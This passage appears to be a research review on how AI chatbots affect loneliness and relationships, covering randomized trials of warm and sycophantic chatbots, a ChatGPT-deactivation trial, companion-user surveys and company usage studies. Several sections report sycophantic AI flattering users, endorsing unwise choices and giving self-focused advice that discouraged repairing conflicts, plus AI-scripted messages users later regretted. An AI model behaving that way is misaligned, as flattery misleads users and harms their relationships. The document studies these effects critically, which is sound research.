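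The AI's warmth had almost no effect on people's loneliness and social connection outside the conversations. Kirk and colleagues combined the two into one score, which differed by 0.04 standard deviations between the warmer and colder groups, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.10. Unlike the Replika trial, this one was large enough to show that even a small effect of 0.2 was very unlikely. But everyone in it talked to an AI, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

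The topic of conversation mattered a little more. People who talked about emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Confiding in AI didn't necessarily harm them, since they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the politics group was a little better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who spent a month on emotional conversations may have missed a benefit they could have had from talking about something else.

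A moderately warm version of the model was the most appealing and produced the most attachment. The warmest version scored lower on both, perhaps because some people found it off-putting. When the researchers scored 100 existing models on the same scale of warmth, the typical one released in 2025 fell between the unaltered model and the moderately warm version. Ordinary assistants may therefore already be warm enough to produce some of this attachment, even though they aren't sold as companions.

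### AI that takes the user's side

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied a different feature, affirmation, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States. Their sycophantic AI agreed with users and supported their reasoning, while their neutral AI offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Both used GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone.

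People went into these conversations wanting different things from AI and from friends. In one study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what kinds of support they would want from AI and from someone close to them. They wanted care and validation much more from the person, but practical advice equally from both. In another study, with 391 people, the sycophantic AI scored no higher than the neutral one for practical advice but higher for care and validation, which people in the first study had mainly wanted from someone close to them.

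In a third study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to choose a friend, partner or relative they would normally talk to about their problem. After discussing the problem with one of the two AIs, participants said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (effect size 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26).

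Both effects are small, and nobody in the study went on to have the conversation. A wife who expects to have to convince her husband may find that he understands at once, but if she feels she has already talked enough, she may never raise the subject with him.

In the largest study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most harm there. The effects could well be smaller in everyday use, where many questions don't involve unwise behavior.

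Users of the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral AI, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 (effect size 0.20). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people. Users of the sycophantic AI still slightly preferred friends and family to the AI for personal advice, but less strongly than users of the neutral AI did.

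This is close to the changed-expectations argument's prediction that people will see their friends as often but enjoy it a little less. Ibrahim and colleagues attributed part of the effect to people comparing the AI with other people. People with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic AI the gap was 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the loss of satisfaction. The researchers assigned the AI at random, but not how understood people felt, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in satisfaction itself.

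Measuring hours of contact can also miss a change in what people talk about. A man might still have dinner with his brother every Thursday but no longer mention trouble at work because he has already discussed it with ChatGPT. His answers about time spent with others would show no displacement, even though his brother now knows less about his life.

The article's main text compares the satisfaction of people who used the sycophantic AI with that of people who used the neutral AI, but not with that of people who used no AI. The researchers tracked satisfaction and social time in surveys during the three weeks, while the no-AI group filled in surveys only at the start and end. The gap between 5.51 and 5.70 may therefore have arisen because the sycophantic AI made people less happy with their friends, or because the neutral AI made them happier by encouraging them to see another side.

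Affirmation could also affect how people behave in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Science*) found that even one conversation with sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot's advice can damage a relationship even if the chatbot writes none of the user's messages. However, Cheng's team measured intentions, and people who say they won't apologise sometimes do later.

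Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a related effect in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral AI did, and were no less able to see that person's point of view. The two results are compatible, since someone can refrain from blaming a friend and still not feel like being the first to try to make up. Ibrahim's team used a neutral AI for comparison because, if the other AI criticises the user, some of the difference may come from the criticism and not from the flattery.

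People may not choose the AI that is best for their relationships. In the last of Ibrahim's five studies, 500 people had short chats with sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, usually because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

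### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement between these trials arises because they compared chatbots with different things. The same chatbot can be worse than a new acquaintance, no better than a diary and more comforting than a colder chatbot.

| Trial | Chatbot use | Compared with | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | At least 140 minutes over 28 days | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Whether voice or topic matters |
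| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 210 minutes over 21 days | Word games | Whether Replika is better or worse than a harmless pastime |
| Li and colleagues | Eight to ten messages a day for 14 days | A fellow student, or a diary | Whether a chatbot can stand in for a new acquaintance |
| Kirk and colleagues | 100 to 200 minutes over four weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | Whether warmth matters |
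| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations over three weeks | Neutral AI | Whether affirmation matters |

The trials also assigned people little time with the chatbot. Ten minutes a day for three weeks comes to three and a half hours, which a devoted user of a companion chatbot might spend in a weekend. The heavy users in Fang's trial came closer to that level, but they chose to use the chatbot that much rather than being assigned to. The trials therefore provide weaker evidence about heavy users, whom critics worry about most, than about light users.

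Many participants also already used AI outside the trials. A third of those in Kirk's trial had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Adding ten minutes a day may not change much for them, whereas taking AI away, as a later trial did, would disrupt an existing habit.

The results also depended on what researchers measured, so a headline about only one outcome can make chatbots look helpful, harmless or addictive. Mood tends to improve right after a chat, as it did in both Li's and Kirk's trials. Loneliness usually doesn't change over several weeks, though PsyPost reports on a study that found talking to Replika can reduce it. Attachment to the AI seems to grow within a month.

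The trials conflict on whether people feel more understood by an AI over time. In Kirk's trial, people felt less understood as the weeks went by, and the feeling faded faster with warmer versions of the AI. In Ibrahim's, people felt more understood over time, especially by the sycophantic AI. One possible reason is that Ibrahim's participants brought a personal dilemma to every conversation, which gave the AI something specific to understand. Kirk's warmer AI also claimed experiences of its own, which may have seemed less convincing by the twentieth conversation. Ibrahim's trial also used a stronger model.

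### What this means for messages written by AI

None of these trials had people use AI to write to one another, and none tested how well participants could talk or write to people afterwards, so they can't show whether delegating this to AI weakens social skills. They are also a poor guide to whether it makes people lonely, because someone who has ChatGPT write to a friend is still in contact with that friend, who may write back or suggest meeting.

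People often describe a quarrel to a chatbot before they decide what to send. In the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic AI said they were more likely to act on its advice than users of the other two AIs, and a content analysis found that the advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. A husband who followed it might send his wife a well-written message explaining why he was right when she was hoping for an apology. This could happen whether he or the chatbot wrote the message.

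Reliance may also grow over time. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics. Relying on it meant wanting to talk problems over with it between sessions, acting on its advice or using information it gave them. The gap between the groups widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Ren and Cho proposed a similar cycle for students' emails, in which using AI leads to more use, but Kirk's finding concerns advice rather than writing.

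If students felt less lonely partly because they had comforted someone, as Li suggests, a student who pasted her partner's bad news into ChatGPT and sent back its reply might miss some of that benefit, perhaps without noticing, even if her partner felt better. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with a fourth group, in which pairs of students text each other but have AI write their replies.

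## A trial that took AI away for two weeks

The trials that gave people a chatbot left a gap in the evidence on displacement, because Fang's team had no group without AI and Ibrahim's compared people's social time only between different kinds of AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away instead, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Between May and July 2026, they paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, assigned at random.

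### Why take AI away

A trial that gives a chatbot to new users measures its effects in the first weeks, when they may still ask colleagues most of their questions out of habit. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years may have stopped asking colleagues long ago, and taking ChatGPT away shows whether they start again. Dora Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use because AI assistants were already common when they planned the study.

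Removing AI doesn't simply reverse the effect of adopting it, though. People who have arranged their work around AI may ask for more help when they suddenly lose it than people who never had it, so their behaviour during a break doesn't show how they behaved before they adopted it. The trial therefore measures how a short break affects established users, and is only weak evidence of how years of AI use affected them.

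To take part, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The payment condition excluded anyone who wanted more money, and those may be the people who rely on AI most. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new conversations, including those on a phone. Use of another company's assistant on a phone would be known only if the participant reported it. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

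The one-day group was the control group and used AI as normal for the other thirteen days. Because everyone had to give up AI for at least a day, it was harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected of each group. The one-day break was also meant to keep people in the control group from dropping out more often than the others.

### Less loneliness and more company

The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations, after allowing for how people answered at the start.

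| What participants reported | Two-week group compared with control group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the break | −0.10 | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Number of people they dealt with each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Support from family and friends | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with their social interactions | +0.14 | No, narrowly |
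| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly either.

The drop in loneliness, 0.10, is half the size that researchers usually call small. A person picked at random from the two-week group would be less lonely than one picked at random from the control group about 53% of the time.

The paper's abstract lists time spent socialising among the significant increases, but the average difference between the groups over the two weeks could be due to chance. The gap did widen significantly as the days went by, as one would expect if people took a while to find other ways of getting help.

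The rise in support is a little odd, because Zhao and colleagues measured it with the Lubben scale, which counts friends and relatives, and that count is unlikely to change much in two weeks. Participants may have been reminded of people they already had in their lives.

Zhao's participants reported more contact with people during the break and about the same working hours, which suggests that AI hadn't been giving them more time for friends by speeding up chores. But working hours don't show how much work they finished. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten frequent users in South Korea keep a diary while they went without such tools for four working days. One admitted to putting things off until the study was over. If Zhao's participants did the same, they may have had more time for people during the break and less afterwards.

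The larger difference at the follow-up doesn't show that the benefit grew. The 0.10 combines several surveys taken during the break, while the 0.16 comes from a single later survey of 442 people, which the researchers analysed differently. It is also unclear why the difference lasted. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the control group, which could explain it. But in the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared, the difference in use was much smaller and could easily be due to chance. Some people may have believed they had cut down more than they had.

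Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it fell no more among those who spent more time using AI each day. This fits better with AI gradually changing whom people turn to than with AI simply taking up their time, in which case the heaviest daily users should have benefited most from giving it up. However, early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, such as age or occupation.

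### Asking a person instead

Productivity was the most frequent purpose of AI use for 84.4% of these participants, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations. Zhao and colleagues think even practical use can replace human contact, because people used to take many practical questions to one another. For example, a woman who asks ChatGPT how to fix a dripping tap, instead of ringing her father, may not hear how his hospital appointment went.

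At the end of the break, people in the two-week group wrote about how their social interactions had changed, and the researchers used a language model to sort the answers by theme. In 7.7% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes, and others had brainstormed with colleagues. In 18.8%, people described seeking more interaction in general. Others mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%), or feeling more present and genuine in conversation (8.5%).

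About as many people reported little or no change in their interactions (42.3%) as described an improvement (41.5%). Another 8.8% said their interactions had got worse or were mixed. The published themes cover only the two-week group, so we can't tell how many people in the control group would have described an improvement over the same period.

The 7.7% comes to about 20 people, too few to account for the result. If nobody else's loneliness had changed, each of them would have had to become about 1.3 standard deviations less lonely (0.10 ÷ 0.077), a very large change for two weeks. Perhaps more people asked for help than thought to mention it. If not, most of the effect must have had another cause, such as fewer distractions.

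Zhao and colleagues also found that after one week, the break had led people to socialise more and enjoy it more. These changes statistically accounted for part of the fall in loneliness by the end, with enjoyment accounting for about twice as much as time spent socialising. But the researchers randomly assigned only the break, not the socialising, so people may have enjoyed company more because they already felt less lonely.

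A separate study offers some evidence that AI replaces requests for help. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing various work tasks with or without AI. They were less inclined to ask a colleague for help when they imagined working with AI, especially for brainstorming. They were more willing to ask when their colleagues could see how they were using the AI. The study measured only intentions in imagined situations, so it is a poor guide to how many real conversations AI replaces.

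The diaries in Oh and colleagues' study help explain why people might prefer AI. Participants assumed others would find their questions tiring. One feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers people with questions they could easily look up. Without AI, some asked anyway, and two found that people helped them more than the chatbot usually did.

People who ask for human help may still end up with AI's answer. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) reports on interviews with 17 computing students at North American universities. When students asked classmates for help, the classmates often passed on AI's answers or suggested asking it directly. Zhao's participants gave up AI while most people around them presumably kept using it. If a whole office stopped at once, colleagues might have more to offer one another, or they might be too busy to answer. The trial also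 didn't include a survey of the relatives and colleagues who took the extra questions, some of whom may have found them a nuisance.

### How firm the result is

The social results are self-reported, and participants knew how long they had gone without AI. Someone paid $80 to give up ChatGPT for two weeks may look for benefits, and daily questions about how many people they had dealt with could lead them to look for social ones. The mood results count somewhat against this explanation, because people who wanted to please the researchers, or were just glad of the money, would probably have reported feeling happier too.

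Dropout is a more awkward problem. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey of the break, compared with 74.3% of the control group, whose bonus for abstaining was only $5.71. Someone who started a new relationship during the study and lost interest in the surveys might drop out of the control group but carry on in the two-week group, with $80 at stake. The control group would then lose some of the people whose loneliness was falling, and the break would look more helpful than it was. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but they could only adjust for things they had measured.

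Zhao and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the size of the one they found. Surveying each person several times made the estimate more precise than a single comparison would have. Still, if the test was two-sided, as most are, a p-value of 0.03 implies a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19, from almost no effect to just under the 0.2 conventionally called small. A significant result is also more likely to be an overestimate when a study can only just detect the effect.

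The p-value is also not corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers had registered separate predictions about loneliness and mood, and correcting for those two would raise it to just over 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Many researchers would not correct predictions registered separately. The difference in loneliness at the follow-up remained narrowly significant after correction.

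The main analysis also departs from the registered plan, which was to compare the groups at the end of the break. The published analysis instead uses all the surveys and adjusts for participants' demographics. Zhao and colleagues disclose this and report that the planned kind of comparison, weighted for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. Those estimates may not be statistically significant, however, because that comparison uses less of the data.

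An OpenAI grant helped pay the participants. The researchers had chosen to study ChatGPT before they received the grant. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not make the company look good.

### Compared with giving up Facebook

The trial's design, including the short break for the control group, comes from research on social media. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 people to stop using either Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election, some for six weeks and others for only the first of those weeks. They combined answers to questions about happiness, depression and anxiety into one score. The longer break improved this score by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, though the Instagram result was not significant after correction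 for the number of outcomes.

Seven earlier experiments, none with more than 2,000 people, had found an average improvement of 0.11, about twice the effect in the much larger trial. The AI trial is closer in size to the earlier experiments, so a larger AI trial might well find a smaller effect on loneliness.

Allcott and colleagues also tracked phone use for some participants. Leaving Facebook cut the time people spent on it by 37 minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes because they spent most of the difference on other apps. People who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before. The shift to offline life had looked larger in an earlier study that relied on people's own reports. Zhao's participants also reported their own socialising, so their shift to offline life could look larger than it was.

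Taking a break from Facebook improved people's mood, but they spent little extra time offline, while people who took a break from AI reported more contact with others and showed no clear change in mood.

For loneliness, a better comparison is *Digital bridges to social connection*, a review that combined five trials in which young people cut down on social media. Loneliness fell by 0.24 standard deviations on average, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.50 to a rise of 0.02. That range is too wide to tell whether giving up AI or cutting down on social media does more to reduce loneliness.

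### Practical tasks and personal messages

The trial is evidence that practical AI use displaces some contact with people. The extra contact could have come entirely from conversations about practical matters such as recipes and spreadsheets. Some participants probably also wrote emails and texts that they would normally have given to AI. A graduate student in Oh and colleagues' study, who usually had ChatGPT revise her English messages to her professor, decided during that study's break that her English didn't have to be perfect. But Zhao and colleagues didn't ask recipients what they thought of participants' messages or test how well anyone wrote or talked, so their trial doesn't show how AI-written messages affect relationships or how delegating communication to AI affects social skills.

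At the follow-up, the two-week group felt 0.18 standard deviations more competent than the control group. Competence here means a general feeling of being capable, and people are poor judges of their own social skill, so this isn't evidence that they had become better at conversation.

The result also may not apply to people who use a chatbot mainly for company. About a fifth of the participants had never used AI for social purposes, and few used it mostly for that. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening because they have no one to talk to might be lonelier without it.

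Losing AI's help with messages could even reduce contact. A man who can't face writing to his estranged brother without ChatGPT may not write at all. To find out, researchers would need to block AI's help with personal messages while allowing its other uses, then count how many messages people sent and how many conversations followed.

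## Surveys and usage records that follow users over time

Researchers in the trials told people when to use AI or when to stop, for five weeks at most. Surveys can follow people for a year while they use chatbots however they like. Companies' usage records cover so many conversations that they can reveal harms too rare to turn up among a thousand volunteers. But nobody assigned these users to groups at random, so it is harder to tell what caused what.

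### Which came first

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. In total, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Each time, they said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as chatting regularly or looking for company. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had done so.

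Surveying the same people repeatedly helps researchers check separately whether lonely people turn to chatbots and whether chatbots make people lonely, since both can be true. In an invented example, a group of people all rate their loneliness at 3 out of 7 in January. If those who were using chatbots socially average 3.4 in May and the others average 3.1, the gap can't be due to the chatbot users having been lonelier in January. Researchers can also compare people who used chatbots equally in January and check whether those who were lonelier then use them more in May.

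Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection that changes less over time.

| Measure | Did it predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling emotionally isolated (one question) | Yes, isolated people used chatbots more | Yes, people who used chatbots more felt more isolated |
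| Feeling socially connected (broader measure) | Yes, less connected people used chatbots more | No significant link |

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Answers to a single question shift with passing moods, so they may have reflected a real change that the broader measure was too stable to show. A single question is also more likely to produce a misleading result. The two may also measure different things. A woman who sees her friends as often as before, but feels they understand her less than ChatGPT does, might report more isolation without having lost any connections.

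Even a clear order of events doesn't prove cause. A failing marriage could both lead a man to ask a chatbot for advice all summer and leave him isolated by the autumn. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, house moves, new relationships and becoming a parent, and none of these predicted more chatbot use later. That makes sudden events a less likely explanation, but a marriage can deteriorate for years without any such event. Folk and Dunn also describe their analyses as exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

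### Who fares worse among companion users

Folk and Dunn grouped advice-seekers with people looking for company. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, focused on Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, including romantic partners, mentors and figures from fiction. The team surveyed 1,131 American users once, and 237 of them also donated their chat histories.

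Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some of this was role-play, so a user who calls a chatbot character her boyfriend may be enjoying a story rather than replacing a relationship. But surveys that record only people's main reason for use probably miss much of the social use.

People whose main reason for using the site was companionship scored about half a point lower than other users on a seven-point scale of well-being, after the researchers adjusted for intensity of use, age and other differences. The gap was wider among those who used the site more intensively or were more willing to confide in their chatbots. These last two patterns appeared only when the researchers identified companionship from people's stated main reason, not from how they described their chatbots.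 The researchers also found no clear sign in the chat histories that intensity mattered.

About 61% of the most revealing conversations dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. People with such troubles would have low well-being whether or not they told a chatbot about them, which suggests one reason to be cautious about concluding that confiding in a chatbot lowers well-being.

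Among users as a whole, more intensive use was associated with *higher* well-being. But the intensity questionnaire covered more than hours of use, including whether people were proud of using chatbots. Contented people may be more likely to say they are proud of a hobby.

The study's figures imply that more intense use went with higher well-being, especially among people with small social networks. For each standard deviation of extra intensity, well-being was about 0.36 points higher among people with small networks (one standard deviation below average) and 0.14 points higher among those with large ones. Public accounts have blurred this finding. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. These people did have lower well-being overall, which may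 explain the confusion.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends. A one-time survey can't show which interpretation is better. Zhang and colleagues also found that people with small social networks were slightly more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but they didn't find that this made up for having few friends. The link between seeking companionship from chatbots and lower well-being was about the same whatever the size of someone's network.

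Other research also suggests that total use is a poor guide to who is struggling. In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Problematic use, neuroticism and social network size were better predictors.

### Chatbots and time with people, a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year to see whether chatbots affect well-being by reducing contact with people. It surveyed 1,182 users at the start and 439 of them again at the end. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the chatbots.

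Among the other 331 people, use had become somewhat more social. At the start, 173 described their chatbots in terms of companionship, and a year later 217 did. People who used chatbots intensively at the start also tended to confide in them more later, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had confided at first. This supports the idea that heavy use can lead to attachment. But a quarter of those who returned had quit, so attachment is not inevitable.

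How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The links the researchers found were with use at the end of that year, when people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

Both links were weak, at −0.17 between intensity and in-person time and about 0.14 between in-person time and well-being. The researchers multiplied them to estimate the effect of intensity on well-being through in-person time, which came to roughly −0.02. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity would therefore have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact, a tenth of the size that researchers usually call small.

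By the published figures, lower in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the link between chatbot use and well-being, although the abstract says it was the main explanation. The remaining link of −0.06 was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the final survey, with one question about the past week. Their data therefore also can't show whether people saw less of others because they used chatbots more, or the other way round.

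The trial in which participants went without AI gives firmer evidence of displacement, but for practical use of ChatGPT rather than companion chatbots.

Another problem was that nearly two-thirds of users didn't complete the final survey, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, which makes some averages misleading. For example, average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the last, but this is poor evidence that anyone became less satisfied. The researchers adjusted their main results for dropout, using what they knew about those who left.

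They think general-purpose assistants could also become companions, and there is some short-term evidence for this. In the five-week trial by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points among people asked to use ordinary chatbots socially.

### A small group with many emotional conversations

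Survey answers depend on memory and honesty, while usage records show what people typed or said. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT had a language model check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, which no person read, for emotional content such as seeking support or expressing affection.

The study's closest analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, each of whom had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. Even in this group, most people rarely showed the signs the model was used to detect, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations.

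An average can hide the people most at risk. Suppose 100 users have ten conversations each, and five of them seek comfort in every conversation while the others never do. Only 5% of all conversations would involve seeking comfort, so it would look like an occasional habit, even though those five people use the chatbot for nothing else.

The "top tenth", though, is a tenth of unusually heavy users, so the share among all ChatGPT users could be much smaller. The researchers also ranked people separately for each sign, so the people who expressed the most affection were not necessarily the ones who sought the most support. Voice conversations set off most of the checks three to ten times as often as typed ones, which makes voice users a poor guide to people who ask for help writing a text message.

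Phang and colleagues followed these heavy users for up to three months. Most of them had emotional conversations about as often over time or less often, but a small group had them more and more often. The records don't show why, because OpenAI had no information about events in these users' lives.

### Messages people wished they hadn't sent

The usage study most relevant to AI-written messages is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often AI leads people to believe false things, adopt moral judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. They call these outcomes *disempowerment*. For example, a man acts against his values if he sends his ex a cutting message that Claude wrote and that he would never have chosen to send.

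A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, or whether a conversation could lead to it. They counted disempowerment as having happened only when they saw some sign of it, such as a user returning to express regret.

| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
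| Signs that someone had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

The 0.018% comes to about 270 conversations and covers every kind of action. Sharma and colleagues describe one group of about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, usually to a romantic interest, a relative or an ex. Many regretted it immediately, and some were rejected, blocked or drawn into arguments as a result. The summary includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrative rather than exact quotations, to protect privacy.

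Fifty cases in 1.5 million conversations is about one in 30,000. The three-week trial of sycophantic AI included at most about 16,000 conversations, so at the same rate it would probably have contained one case or none. Only very large sets of records can show that harms this rare occur.

But one in 30,000 understates the risk of regretting an AI-written message, because most of the conversations had nothing to do with personal messages. About 40% were about software. If 2% of the conversations had produced a personal message, for example, the rate would be about one in 600. The true rate is probably higher still, since most people who regret a text have little reason to tell the chatbot. People may also never mention good outcomes, such as making up with a sister after sending an apology Claude wrote, so the records can't show whether such messages do more harm than good.

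It is also hard to know what people regretted, since people regretted impulsive messages before chatbots could write them. Someone who sends an AI-written breakup text and cries afterwards may wish they had used their own words, or that they hadn't ended the relationship.

More commonly, users had Claude script a relationship step by step. In one group of conversations, people asked what to say to a romantic interest over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the time to send each message, such as after three or four hours. Users mostly sent the text with little or no change, then came back for the next message. This is close to complete delegation, and it shows that the habit critics describe exists.

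According to the summary of this group, users did this "without developing independent communication capacity", but the transcripts can't establish that because they contain what people typed to Claude and nothing about how they talked on the date. The researchers also didn't set out to measure lost skill. They count it as disempowerment only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of delegation is about whether wording an apology is a skill people need in that way.

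Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but Claude or its users may have changed, or different people may have started giving ratings.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic studied their own companies' products, though both teams included outside academics. Outsiders can't check the results against the original conversations, which are private, and a company can choose not to publish an analysis that makes it look bad. Both teams also used their own companies' models to do the classifying. At Anthropic, over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose test because the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. Still, neither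 paper reads like an advertisement, and both teams published the instructions they gave their models. Independent researchers could use these instructions on chat histories that volunteers donate.

### Measuring reliance on AI-written messages

Usage records show how often someone asks an AI to write a message, but not whether they could manage without that help. Milton and colleagues found that existing questionnaires on emotional dependence can also miss this.

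Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, describes a free online self-check for people who wonder whether they rely on AI too much. It covers reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. In two of the items, users report how often they draft personal or sensitive messages to friends, family or colleagues "by getting an AI to write them first", and whether they now write such messages entirely on their own more or less often than before they used AI regularly.

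Alam says there is no evidence that PAUSE is reliable or valid, and that people should use it only to reflect on their habits. To validate it, researchers would need to check that people give similar answers a few weeks apart, that their answers match what they do, and that high scorers find it harder to write without AI. They can't use visitors' answers for this because the site deliberately doesn't store them. Alam mentions validated questionnaires on AI dependence, including one for Chinese undergraduates and one about schoolwork, but these weren't designed to measure reliance on AI for personal messages.

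The scoring also makes PAUSE a poor measure of this habit. The communication score averages seven items, each worth 0 to 4 points, and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. One item covers having AI write personal messages, while the other six cover matters such as preferring AI's responses to people's and having had a long conversation without AI that week. Someone who almost always has AI write their personal messages, but whose answers to the other six items show no reliance, would average 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57 points. That converts to a score of 14, which is in the lowest band, "minimal offloading signal". The question comparing people's habits with those before AI doesn't count towards the score.

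Frequency of use also doesn't show who depends on the help. A woman who has AI draft a message only twice a year may be unable to answer her father without it. A better questionnaire would ask what happens when AI isn't available, including whether people put off replying, feel anxious or don't reply at all. It would also distinguish people who send AI's draft unchanged from those who rewrite it. Researchers could then test the answers by asking participants to reply, without a chatbot, to a difficult message from a friend.
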